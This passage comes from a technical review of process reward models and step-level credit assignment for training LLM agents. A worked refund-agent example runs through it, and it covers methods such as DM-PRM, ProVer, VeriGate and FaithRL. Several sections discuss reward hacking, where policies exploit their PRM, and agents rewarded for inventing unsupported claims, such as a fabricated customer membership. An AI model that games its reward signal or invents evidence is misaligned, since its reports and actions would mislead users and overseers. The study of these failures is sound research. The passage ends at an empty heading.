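A judge can also use tools. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that plans its checks, works through the solution in small parts and runs Python code for calculations. It checks forwards from the premises, to see whether each part follows, and backwards from the answer, to see whether the solution meets every condition of the problem. When choosing among 128 solutions, it picked a correct one for 79.0% of MATH problems, compared with 70.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. On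 the easier GSM8K, the PRM did slightly better, with 95.4% to the verifier's 93.3%. The verifier checks solutions step by step, but its reward and verdict concern the whole solution, so these results do not show how accurately it judges individual steps.

Long written checks take a lot of compute, so some researchers are looking for methods that need less. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a verifier that reads the solution-writing model's internal activations at the end of each reasoning step instead of the text. It has about 2 million parameters, and it matched or beat a text-based verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 comparisons. The verifier learned from outcome labels and ranks whole solutions, so it predicts whether an answer will be right. Although it reads internal activations, it does not measure causal faithfulness, meaning which considerations led to the answer.

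### Exact checkers

For some kinds of reasoning, a program can prove whether a step is valid. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes FOVER, a method that uses two such programs to label steps. Z3 determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. It can check an inference by testing the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true, the conclusion follows. Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks the steps of a formal mathematical proof. A language model writes solutions to problems in logic and theorem proving, and the programs mark the wrong steps without needing human annotators or continuations. A PRM then learns from these labels.

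An exact checker could catch the fault in Run B. The premises would be that members have 60 days, other customers have 30, and 45 days have passed, and the conclusion would be that a refund is due. Z3 would find a case in which the premises hold but the conclusion does not, because the customer is not a member. The step would fail until the agent had retrieved the membership. But a person or program has to translate the conversation into logic, and the result depends on the translation. If the translator copies the agent's invented claim into the premises, the step passes. An exact checker measures logical validity, which is one part of correctness. It measures evidence support only if every premise comes from the record.

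*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checking to produce faulty reasoning whose first error is already known. According to the paper, labels from continuations offer little control over which errors a dataset contains and where they occur. With a symbolic checker, a developer can choose both. In principle, developers could use this method to fill the gap in PRM800K by producing runs that reach the right conclusion but use a premise that has no source.

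The hope behind FOVER is that a PRM trained on formal problems will also judge ordinary reasoning, which no program can check. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, set out to explain why this should work. Without the terms that shrink as the number of labelled steps grows, their bound is

error on new tasks ≤ error on the training labels + Δ + D(1 + 2L)

Δ is the probability that the checker's label is wrong. The paper calls it the "formal verification accuracy", but defines it as an error rate, so smaller is better. D is the distance between the distributions of steps in the formal tasks and in the new tasks, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. L measures how sharply the PRM's scores can change between similar steps.

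Exact labels bring Δ close to zero but don't affect D. Formal logic and refund conversations have almost no sentences in common, so D is probably close to 1 for that pair. The right side of the bound then exceeds 1, and since no error rate can be higher than 1, the bound guarantees nothing. It is informative only for tasks that resemble the formal ones. The distance D also compares only the steps themselves, so the bound assumes that a step deserves the same label wherever it appears. This is false for evidence support, where "This customer is a member" is a good step only after a lookup. A PRM trained on formal problems may still be useful for agents, but only tests on agent trajectories could show this.

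Few agent tasks allow exact checking, because the rules are usually written in ordinary language that leaves room for interpretation, and several actions may be reasonable at the same point. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that, unlike in mathematics, the correctness of a single agent action is "not clear-cut", which is why developers of agent PRMs rely on eventual outcomes instead. Its own method checks each step against a contract derived from the declared types of a function's inputs and outputs. Such a check needs no labels, and it is exhaustive when it concerns only structure. A contract could reject a refund call that has a date in place of the order number. It would accept the refund in Run B, because the call is well formed and the fault is in the reason for making it. Some narrower questions have exact answers, such as whether a given user may open a given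 file. For most of what an agent writes, developers have to choose among the other sources or combine them.

None of the sources establishes causal faithfulness, since annotators, judges and proof checkers work only from the written trace. Continuations come a little closer because they show whether adding a sentence changes how often the agent succeeds, but not whether the agent acted on the reason given in that sentence.

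| Source | What it measures | Main cost | Verdict on the unsupported claim in Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Correctness, with some progress; evidence support if the instructions ask for it | Expert time for every trajectory | Flagged if annotators have to look for a source |
| Repeated continuations | Chance of success after a step, and hence progress | Several further attempts per step; for agents, a copy of the environment | Highest score, because the customer is a member |
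| Model judges | Whatever the prompt or the training reward asks for, usually correctness | Computing time for long written checks; human labels to test the judge | Depends on the prompt; training on outcomes alone gives no reason to flag it |
| Exact checkers | Logical validity; evidence support if all premises come from the record | Translating the task and its rules into a formal language | Rejected, unless the translation includes the claim as a premise |

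## How step scores enter reinforcement fine-tuning

Step scores, wherever they come from, change a model only through the advantages of its tokens. Researchers have proposed several formulas for converting scores into advantages, and the same score can encourage a step under one formula and discourage it under another.

### One advantage for a whole run

GRPO samples a group of G attempts at the same task. If R₁, …, R_G are their outcome rewards, the advantage of attempt i is

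A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The four refund runs have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, so both the mean and the standard deviation are 0.5.

| Run | Outcome reward | Calculation | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (checks everything) | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 | +1 |
| B (invents the membership) | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 | +1 |
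| C (misreads the rules) | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 | −1 |
| D (never finds the order) | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 | −1 |

Some versions leave out the division, which would give +0.5 and −0.5 here. The algorithm applies A_i to every token the model wrote in attempt i. The invented membership in Run B therefore gets the same +1 as every step of Run A, and the sound lookup in Run C gets the same −1 as the misreading.

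A task also gives GRPO no training signal when all attempts have the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, or about 43% of the time for p = 0.1 and eight attempts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of its MATH training problems, and still on 39.9% after one pass through the data. The share can be even higher for agents. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first training round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks in ALFWorld and on 14 of 16 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

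Step scores could help with both problems by dividing credit among the steps of a run and by distinguishing better steps from worse ones when no run succeeds.

### Sums and minimums

Suppose a verifier checks whether each step in the four refund runs is correct and supported by evidence. It gives +1 to a sound step, 0 to a sensible step that achieves nothing, −2 to a mistake or an unsupported claim, and −1 to a decision based on either. The scores are invented.

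| Run | Step scores, in order |
|---|---|
| A | Order lookup +1, rules +1, membership lookup +1, refund +1 |
| B | Order lookup +1, membership claim −2, refund −1 |
| C | Order lookup +1, membership lookup +1, misread rules −2, refusal −1 |
| D | Empty search 0, refusal −1 |

Reinforcement learning traditionally credits a step with its own reward and all later ones:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

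The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of distant rewards. With γ = 1, the four steps of Run C have returns of −1, −2, −3 and −1. The membership lookup scored +1, but its return is −2 because it includes the negative scores of the misreading and the refusal that followed. Adding up rewards also favours longer runs. The first step of Run A has a return of 4, and five true but irrelevant sentences about the headset's warranty, at +1 each, would raise it to 9.

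Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identified this sum as the main reason why training on PRM scores fails. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train models on mathematics problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, a model that had averaged 39.5 on five mathematics benchmarks before training was down to about 30. As a replacement, they proposed crediting a step with the lowest score still to come. If w is the worst step of a solution with n steps, then

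G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Run C now has returns of −2, −2, −2 and 0. The return can't exceed the highest possible single score, so padding a good run with warranty sentences gains nothing. In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then adds them up as before:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to the lowest score. The experiments use T = 0.1, which gives the lowest score nearly all the weight unless another score is very close to it.

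Using the minimum made training much more stable, but its effect on final accuracy is less clear. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with outcome rewards alone gave an average score of 48.3 across the five benchmarks. The paper reports 49.3 for PRM rewards alone, but the five individual scores average 48.3, the same as with outcome rewards. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems to the PRM rewards raised the average to 53.3, but nearly all the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On two other base models, the combination scored 2.0 and 2.7 points higher than the better of the two reward types alone. The benefit for speed is larger, since training with the PRM needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. With PRM rewards alone, however, the model eventually exploited the PRM in every experiment.

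Neither formula fixes the problem in Run C, because both penalise earlier steps for later mistakes. The minimum penalises the membership lookup as heavily as the misreading of the rules. Penalising earlier steps makes some sense in a mathematical proof, where an early line can commit the solver to a bad approach, but looking up a membership does not cause an agent to misread the rules.

### Rewarding progress

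Setlur and colleagues proposed a different step reward in 2024. Their reward is an estimate of how much a step improves the chance of success:

r_t = A^μ(s_t, a_t) = Q^μ(s_t, a_t) − V^μ(s_t)

Here V and Q have their earlier meanings, for a policy μ that would complete the task from that point and may differ from the one in training. If each action has a predictable effect, the reward equals the progress V(s′) − V(s), and the progress of a whole run adds up neatly:

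[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [R − V(s_{n−1})] = R − V(s₀)

Adding up the progress made at each step cancels the intermediate values, leaving only the difference between the final value and the starting value. All attempts at a task start from the same state s₀, so ranking them by total progress gives the same order as ranking them by outcome. Warranty sentences score zero because they don't change the chance of success.

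Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this holds more generally, even if actions have random effects. With J(π) for the expected outcome reward of policy π, the argument rests on a standard identity:

J(π) = J(μ) + E_π[Σ_t A^μ(s_t, a_t)]

Since J(μ) does not depend on π, the policy with the most total progress also has the best outcomes, whatever μ is. Maximizing total Q, where Q is the expected success after a step, does not guarantee this. Jia and colleagues constructed a task in which the policy that collects the most Q falls at least 1/3 short of the best possible expected reward. This can happen when Q stays high throughout a promising situation, so that an agent collects more Q by lingering there than by finishing.

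The proof also limits how far progress rewards can support the central claim. If they leave the best policy unchanged, they can only help the model find it sooner. They cannot teach the model to prefer evidence unless the outcome reward already encourages this. The unsupported membership claim in the earlier illustration, with its estimated progress of +0.25, would still earn a reward.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

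Estimating progress by sampling continuations is expensive. PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025, derives token rewards from outcome labels instead. It uses two language models, a fixed reference model π_ref and a reward model π_φ that starts as a copy of it. The reward for token y_t is

r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text)]

where β is a scaling constant. During training, the developer adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these rewards over a response predicts whether the final answer is correct. If π_φ ends up giving a token twice the probability that π_ref gives it, the token's reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β. Nobody labels individual steps, and new outcome labels can keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes.

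Cheng and colleagues note that such methods still rely heavily on checked final answers. In their comparison, a PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9, while their own model averaged a close 48.3 with outcome rewards alone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* simplifies the idea further and extends it to agents whose actions have random effects. It shows that comparing a policy already trained by reinforcement learning with a reference policy gives an implicit advantage function without extra training, and proposes using this function to guide search or monitor agents.

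Like continuation labels, these rewards favour an unsupported claim if it usually leads to success.

### Training agents on estimated success

Two papers from 2025 introduced methods called AgentPRM. Choudhury's method, from February, alternates between training a PRM and training the agent. In each round, the agent makes 10,000 attempts, and the label for an action is the average outcome of all attempts that took it in the same situation. A PRM learns to predict these averages. The agent then writes pairs of alternative responses, the PRM ranks them, and online DPO (direct preference optimization) makes the preferred response more likely. A penalty keeps the agent close to its previous version, because the PRM was trained only on that version's attempts.

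A 3-billion-parameter model that had first learned from demonstrations succeeded in 64.9% of unfamiliar ALFWorld games. Three rounds of training raised its success rate to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. GPT-4o, which was only prompted, reached 65.7%. These results show that the method works, but not how much the step scores contributed, because the main comparison includes no agent trained on outcomes alone.

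This PRM predicts Q, which Jia and colleagues warn against, but their counterexample does not apply here because Choudhury uses the PRM to compare two responses to the same situation. Subtracting V from both scores would turn Q into progress without changing which response ranks higher.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, published in November, argue that a PRM should capture both "promise", the chance of success after a step, and progress. Let M_t be the PRM's prediction after step t and Q̂_t the corresponding label. Apart from a constant factor, the training loss for a step is

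(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

The first term penalises errors in the predicted chance of success, and the second penalises errors in how that chance changes from one step to the next. Temporal-difference learning provides the labels by comparing successive predictions within a run and tying the last one to the actual outcome. This avoids sampling new continuations at every step.

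The clearest results are for search, where the PRM scores several candidate actions at each turn and the agent keeps the best ones. With a 3-billion-parameter agent and the widest search, the success rate on WebShop was 76.0%, compared with 54.5% for a PRM trained only on promise and 57.0% for an outcome reward model. The corresponding rates on TextCraft, a crafting game, were 56.7%, 44.3% and 43.3%. On BabyAI, a set of navigation puzzles, the two PRMs performed almost equally well, at 89.8% and 89.1%. The scores therefore help choose actions, but scores that work well for search do not always work well as training rewards, as Cheng and colleagues found with summed rewards.

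Treating progress as M_t − M_{t−1} assumes that each action has a predictable result. In the earlier example, the expected chance of success after the email search was 0.6, and the empty result lowered it to 0.3. Suppose the agent then asks the customer for the order number, which raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5. This step makes progress of +0.2, but the difference between successive predictions is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the formula penalizes a sensible step for the earlier empty result.

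### Adding a judgement to the advantage

DM-PRM, the method that Fan and colleagues published in December 2026, keeps the GRPO advantage and adds a separate credit for each step. The scores come from Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It reads the task and the whole log, including whether the attempt succeeded, and estimates for every step the probability p that it made progress towards completing the task. The advantage of step k in run i becomes

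A_{i,k} = A_i + w × (p_{i,k} − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the group, and w is a weight. A lower limit of 0.1 on σ prevents tiny differences between scores from becoming large credits. Each step gets credit only for its own score, so a later mistake does not count against it.

The invented scores for the refund runs can replace the probabilities, since standardising removes differences in scale. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.18 over the 13 steps.

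| Step | Outcome advantage | Standardised score | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, membership lookup | +1 | +0.85 | +1.85 | +1.25 |
| Run B, unsupported claim | +1 | −1.70 | −0.70 | +0.49 |
| Run C, membership lookup | −1 | +0.85 | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| Run C, misread rules | −1 | −1.70 | −2.70 | −1.51 |
| Run D, empty search | −1 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With a weight of 1, training discourages the unsupported claim and almost stops penalizing the lookup in Run C. With a weight of 0.3, it still encourages the claim, but less than before. The claim's advantage turns negative at a weight of about 0.6, and the lookup's turns positive at about 1.2. So even an accurate verifier can fail to change the direction of training if its scores are given too little weight.

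The calculation assumes a verifier that checks evidence, whereas DM-PRM scores progress. A progress verifier would probably score both the claim and the refund in Run B favorably. If it gave each +1, the claim's advantage at a weight of 1 would be +1.61, so adding the step score would reinforce the invented claim more strongly than the outcome reward alone.

The method works well for making agents succeed. Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 150 rounds, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task. On ALFWorld, they repeated the training three times for GRPO with and without the step credit.

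| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |

GiGPO compares actions taken from identical situations in different attempts. It needs no PRM, but it gives no step signal when situations don't recur. DM-PRM also learned faster, reaching 80% in the ALFWorld validation runs after 70 rounds, compared with 120 for GiGPO, while GRPO never reached 80%. In one group of eight failed attempts, DM-PRM gave high scores for reaching and opening the fridge and for taking a potato, and scores near zero for actions that did nothing. Scoring an entire training run cost less than $20.

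The baseline μ had to be changed for WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low while its searches score high. Comparing every step with the group average therefore taught the agent to browse more and buy less. To avoid favouring one kind of action over another, the researchers compared purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. They also lowered the weight to 0.3.

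Step scores could similarly discourage evidence gathering. On ALFWorld, actions such as looking around, examining objects and checking the inventory fell from 23% to 3% of steps. Most of them were probably useless there, and the agent's success rate rose. But a customer service agent gets evidence by looking things up, and a verifier that scores a lookup as no progress when it only confirms a likely guess would discourage such lookups too.

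### Testing a judgement before rewarding it

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a model's judgement only to decide where to look. Their method, ProVer, has three stages. A judge model first compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The system then restores the environment to its state just before the segment and runs eight fresh continuations, and does the same just after it. The difference in success rates is the estimated effect of the segment:

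Δ = (success rate after the segment) − (success rate before it)

If Δ is positive, the method adds it to the advantage of every token the model wrote in the segment. Otherwise, it leaves the advantages unchanged. The method applies only to groups in which some attempts, but fewer than half, succeed. It runs continuations from only two points of one attempt instead of from every step.

Several comparisons isolate the effects of the method's parts. The figures are for a 4-billion-parameter model. In SearchQA, the agent answers a set of questions by searching a collection of documents.

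| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| CriticSearch: a judge's labels used directly as credit | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| ProVer with a randomly chosen segment | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| ProVer | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

Extra attempts alone did not help, and random segments helped only on SearchQA, so both the judge's choice of segment and the way the method uses the continuations matter. The comparison with CriticSearch gives good support for testing the judge's opinion on ALFWorld and SearchQA, but ProVer and CriticSearch were level on WebShop. Averaged over the three environments, ProVer gained 4.3 percentage points over GRPO for this model and 5.4 for one with 2 billion parameters. The paper reports variation across repeated evaluations, which does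 not show how much the results would change with retraining.

With only eight continuations at each point, Δ is noisy. The estimate is unbiased, but the method discards negative values, so segments with no effect receive a small bonus on average. Choosing segments well reduces the problem. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the judge's proposals had a positive Δ, compared with 19.5% of random ones.

Testing with continuations protects against a judge that is wrong about what leads to success, but not against a guess that happens to succeed. Suppose Run B appeared in a group with more failures and the judge proposed the membership claim. With the same continuation results as in the earlier illustration, Δ would be +0.25, so the invented claim would pass the test and receive a bonus. The sound lookup in Run C would still be penalized, because ProVer doesn't change the advantages of failed attempts.

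### Scoring steps only when every attempt fails

VeriGate uses the PRM only when GRPO has nothing to learn from. If a group contains both successes and failures, it runs ordinary GRPO. If every attempt fails, it adds up the PRM scores from each step to the end of the attempt and standardises these sums over all steps in the group. Cheng and colleagues blamed this kind of sum for collapse, but VeriGate uses it only in groups with no correct answer. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the resulting advantages stay the same if every sum in a group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. A habit that raises all scores equally, such as a particular style of writing, is therefore not rewarded.

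The paper reports accuracy gains of about 20% and 12% on six mathematics benchmarks, but these are averages of relative improvements. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. A GRPO variant without a PRM reached 26.6% on the smaller model, so step scores may account for little more than one percentage point of its gain.

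Restricting when the PRM applied had a larger effect. Without the restriction, VeriGate averaged 21.7 on the smaller model, below GRPO. A simpler method multiplied the PRM's step scores into one reward for the whole solution. It averaged 10.0 when this reward replaced the outcome reward everywhere, and 26.7 when this reward applied only to groups with no successful solution.

Agrawal and colleagues also claim that VeriGate improves reasoning. They base this on a second PRM, not used in training, which gave VeriGate's solutions an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the simpler method's. This suggests that VeriGate overfits less to the PRM used in training. But the second PRM, from Math-Shepherd, was trained to predict success and is poor at finding invalid steps, and the comparison does not include ordinary GRPO.

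VeriGate would make no difference to the refund runs. Two of the four succeed, so it would apply the original advantages and fully reinforce the invented membership.

### The case against step rewards

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model lists PRMs among the approaches that did not work, and gives three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefits did not justify the additional computation.

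Jia and colleagues raise a more fundamental doubt, which is whether step labels contain much that a learner couldn't recover from outcomes. Suppose a dataset contains N trajectories of H steps, each with only its total reward. A learner can look for a step-reward function r̂ whose sums match these totals as closely as possible. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for any policy π,

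|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^{3/2} × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

The left side is the error in judging policy π by the reconstructed rewards instead of the true ones. |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor." C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of how often π produces the pair to how often the pair occurs in the data.

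The result is surprising because the reconstruction could value one step 0.5 too high and another 0.5 too low and still match every total. The proof rules out such canceling errors for situations that occur often. If many runs reach the same situation by different routes and continue in different ways, a wrong value for one part of a run would mean that some of the reconstructed totals do not match. The learner can therefore recover enough from outcomes to compare policies, and any algorithm designed for step rewards can use the reconstructed rewards.

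The theorem allows outcome supervision to need more examples than process supervision. Jia and colleagues write in the published abstract that outcome supervision is "no more statistically difficult", but they add in the full paper that this holds up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, H. Under their bound, the amount of data that guarantees a given error grows with H³, so going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies it by 125, though the true requirement may be lower.

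### Do long agent tasks meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes a fixed dataset collected by one policy. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces new data as it changes, and Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case that learns efficiently from outcomes alone, provided that a single distribution of situations and actions can cover what all the candidate policies do. But the paper also constructs a two-step task in which outcome feedback requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With step feedback, the number grows only with d².

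Coverage is a bigger problem for agents. The proof relies on different runs passing through the same situation, and on the situation containing everything that matters for what follows. A language model's situation is the whole text so far, which hardly ever repeats. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO. When each new token becomes part of the situation, their measure of coverage essentially reduces to comparing entire trajectories, the requirement they set out to avoid. If a new policy were 1.1 times as likely as the old one to make each choice in a trajectory, it would be about 117 times as likely to produce the whole trajectory after 50 choices, and more than 10⁴¹ times as likely after 1,000.

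Some tasks can be described more compactly. In ALFWorld, the agent's location and the positions of objects may be enough, and GiGPO's good results there suggest that situations recur. Conversations with customers are harder to describe this way. Coverage also fails if the data contains no successes, as in most of the early groups on WebShop, because the actions that complete the task may never occur.

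The learner also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. This is easy to satisfy in theory for the refund task, since one valid solution gives the whole outcome reward to the last step and zero to every other step. But that solution doesn't show which earlier step was good. The theorem guarantees accurate comparisons between policies, but it doesn't guarantee accurate labels for individual steps.

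The theorem's most important assumption for the central claim is that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Labels for evidence support do not add up this way, since Runs A and B have the same outcome but differ in support. Jia and colleagues show that step supervision may be redundant for achieving success, but their theorem does not apply when a developer wants something the outcome does not measure.

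### What the agent results answer

The agent results from 2026 counter part of DeepSeek's case. A turn with a tool call is a natural step, so defining a step is easier than in free-form reasoning. The overhead can also be small. ProVer increased the tokens the 4-billion-parameter agent generated per training step by 2% to 17%, depending on the environment, and DM-PRM needs no labelled steps. Both raised success rates well above those of ordinary GRPO.

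The objection about reward hacking has held up better. Cheng and colleagues, who set out to make PRMs work in training, still call reward hacking inevitable when the PRM is the only source of reward, and Choudhury's agent, trained only on PRM rankings, eventually exploited its PRM. DM-PRM, ProVer and VeriGate all keep the outcome reward and limit the role of the step scores. Their experiments use models with at most 7 billion parameters, in simulated shops and households or on mathematics problems. DeepSeek's conclusion concerned a far larger model, so these experiments do not test it at that scale.

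ProVer's results fit Jia and colleagues' view that outcome supervision lags because of the algorithms, not because outcomes contain too little information. ProVer determines the size of its step credit entirely from outcomes, yet giving ordinary GRPO the same number of extra attempts did not improve it. However, ProVer can restart from the middle of an attempt, an advantage that Jia and colleagues' main theorem does not cover. DM-PRM is weaker evidence for their view because its decision model adds outside knowledge about household tasks and shopping.

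The agent studies measured success, speed, cost and some habits, such as revisiting the same places. Neither these measurements nor the studies' step scores covered whether the agents' claims were supported by what the agents had read. A training method can account for this support by changing what the step score measures and keeping much of the rest of the method. For example, Gui and colleagues' FaithRL reweights advantages according to the evidence behind each step.

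## Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

Search agents, which answer questions by looking up documents, often succeed the way Run B did. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) examined Search-R1, a search agent trained with outcome rewards. They studied 500 attempts on each of three sets of multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one document. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 44.9% of the attempts with a correct answer were free of errors. Another 21.6% contained a claim with no evidence behind it, and 29.9% drew a conclusion from an irrelevant document. On HotpotQA, which was easier, 80.4% of the attempts with a correct answer were free of errors.

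### Checking a claim against the record

To judge whether evidence supports a step, a verifier has to extract the step's claims and match them to documents or tool results. For example, in the step "The customer is a member, so the 60-day limit applies and a refund is due," records could confirm that the customer is a member and that the 60-day limit applies to members. No record contains the third claim, that a refund is due, so it has to follow from the other two and the purchase date.

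GraphRail, the system that Jeon and colleagues propose, carries out the extraction and the matching separately. A language model rewrites each step as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (customer, membership status, member). It does the same for the question and the retrieved documents. A program then shortlists the three document triples most similar to a claim, compares them with it field by field, and scores each by its weakest field:

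match score = min(subject similarity, relation similarity, object similarity)

A score of at least 0.60 counts as a match. Suppose the only record is that the customer subscribes to the shop's newsletter, and its similarities to the membership claim are 1.0 for the subject and 0.5 for both the relation and the object (these numbers are invented). The claim fails because the score is the minimum of the three, 0.5. If the score were the average, 0.67, the claim would pass.

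Comparing a sentence with the documents shows whether it is supported, but judging its relevance requires comparing it with the question. GraphRail breaks the question into requirements with blanks, such as "the customer's membership status is X", and checks whether the reasoning addresses each one. The agent should drop the sentence about the headset's warranty, because it is supported but addresses no requirement. It should look up the membership claim in Run B, which addresses a requirement but lacks support. A single score would not distinguish between these faults.

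When GraphRail audits a finished attempt, it compares each step only with documents that the agent had retrieved before writing that step. If an agent invents a membership and confirms it two turns later, the original claim still counts as unsupported.

### How FaithRL divides credit

Gui and colleagues use evidence to decide how much of the GRPO advantage each step receives. Their method, FaithRL, needs questions with known evidence. They train on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset that includes intermediate questions and answers. A language model turns the intermediate answers into statements, which form the required evidence set. For a question about who wrote "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" and when he died, the statements are that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. The model being trained receives all the documents in its prompt and does not search. For some questions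 a necessary document is missing, and the correct response is "I don't know".

The outcome reward depends on how the model performed before training. If x₀ was its rate of correct responses and y₀ its rate of hallucinated answers, the reward is

- +y₀ for a correct answer, or for "I don't know" when the documents are insufficient
- 0 for a needless "I don't know"
- −x₀ for a hallucination, meaning any other wrong answer

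On MuSiQue, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was correct 59.2% of the time and hallucinated 16.3% of the time. At those rates, the reward would be +0.163 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −0.592 for a hallucination. If the model knows that a question is answerable, attempting it has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163), or 78%. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, any guess with a chance of being right would have a positive expected reward. The threshold is lower for a model that hallucinates more (it would be 62% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), so a weak model is less likely to learn to refuse everything.

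A larger language model then reads each sentence of the reasoning and returns V = 1 or V = 0. Its instructions combine support and relevance. A sentence passes only if it contains meaningful reasoning that the required evidence fully supports. Plans and restatements of the question fail. The verdict determines a factor M, by which the algorithm multiplies the advantage A:

M = α + (1 − α)V if A > 0

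M = α + (1 − α)(1 − V) if A ≤ 0

With α = 0.2, an unsupported step in a good run receives 20% of the credit, and a supported step in a bad run receives 20% of the penalty. In the refund example, C and D wrongly refuse a refund, so both receive −x₀, while A and B receive +y₀. Standardising these four rewards gives +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, whatever the values of x₀ and y₀.

| Step | Advantage before weighting | V | Factor M | Advantage after weighting |
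|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run B, order lookup | +1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Run B, membership claim | +1 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Run B, refund based on the claim | +1 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Run C, order lookup | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Run C, membership lookup | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Run C, misread rules | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Run C, refusal based on the misreading | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The sound lookups in Run C are now penalised much less than the misreading. But training still makes the invented membership in Run B more likely, because M is never negative and so can shrink an advantage but not reverse it. Gui and colleagues set α to 0 in their main experiments, which removes all credit for the invention but does not penalise it. The invention may still become rarer, because Run A's lookup gets full credit, and making the lookup more likely leaves less probability for the invention at the same point in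 the task.

The outcome reward would also treat Run D better if the agent had honestly said that it could not tell whether a refund was due. With Qwen's rates, the rewards for Runs A, B, C and D would be 0.163, 0.163, −0.592 and 0, and the advantages before weighting would be +0.74, +0.74, −1.69 and +0.21. Admitting ignorance would therefore no longer count as heavily against the agent as making a wrong decision.

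The table is based on a verifier that checks each step against only the evidence the agent has retrieved so far. FaithRL's verifier checks against the whole required set, which in this task would include the statement that the customer is a member, so it would pass the invented claim. This difference hardly matters for answerable questions when every document is in the prompt, but an agent that gathers its own evidence needs the stricter check. Unanswerable questions raise a similar problem, because the paper's definition of their evidence set still includes the missing fact. A step that supplies this fact from memory would therefore count as supported.

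Another design rewards evidence only when the answer is not fully correct. *GraphCert* (2026), which trains models to reason over graphs of facts, scores the answer from 0 to 1, then adds a fraction of the difference between that score and 1 for matching evidence. A fully correct answer gets the full reward regardless of its evidence. This gives partial credit to a run like C, but Run B still gets a perfect score.

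### What the gains consist of

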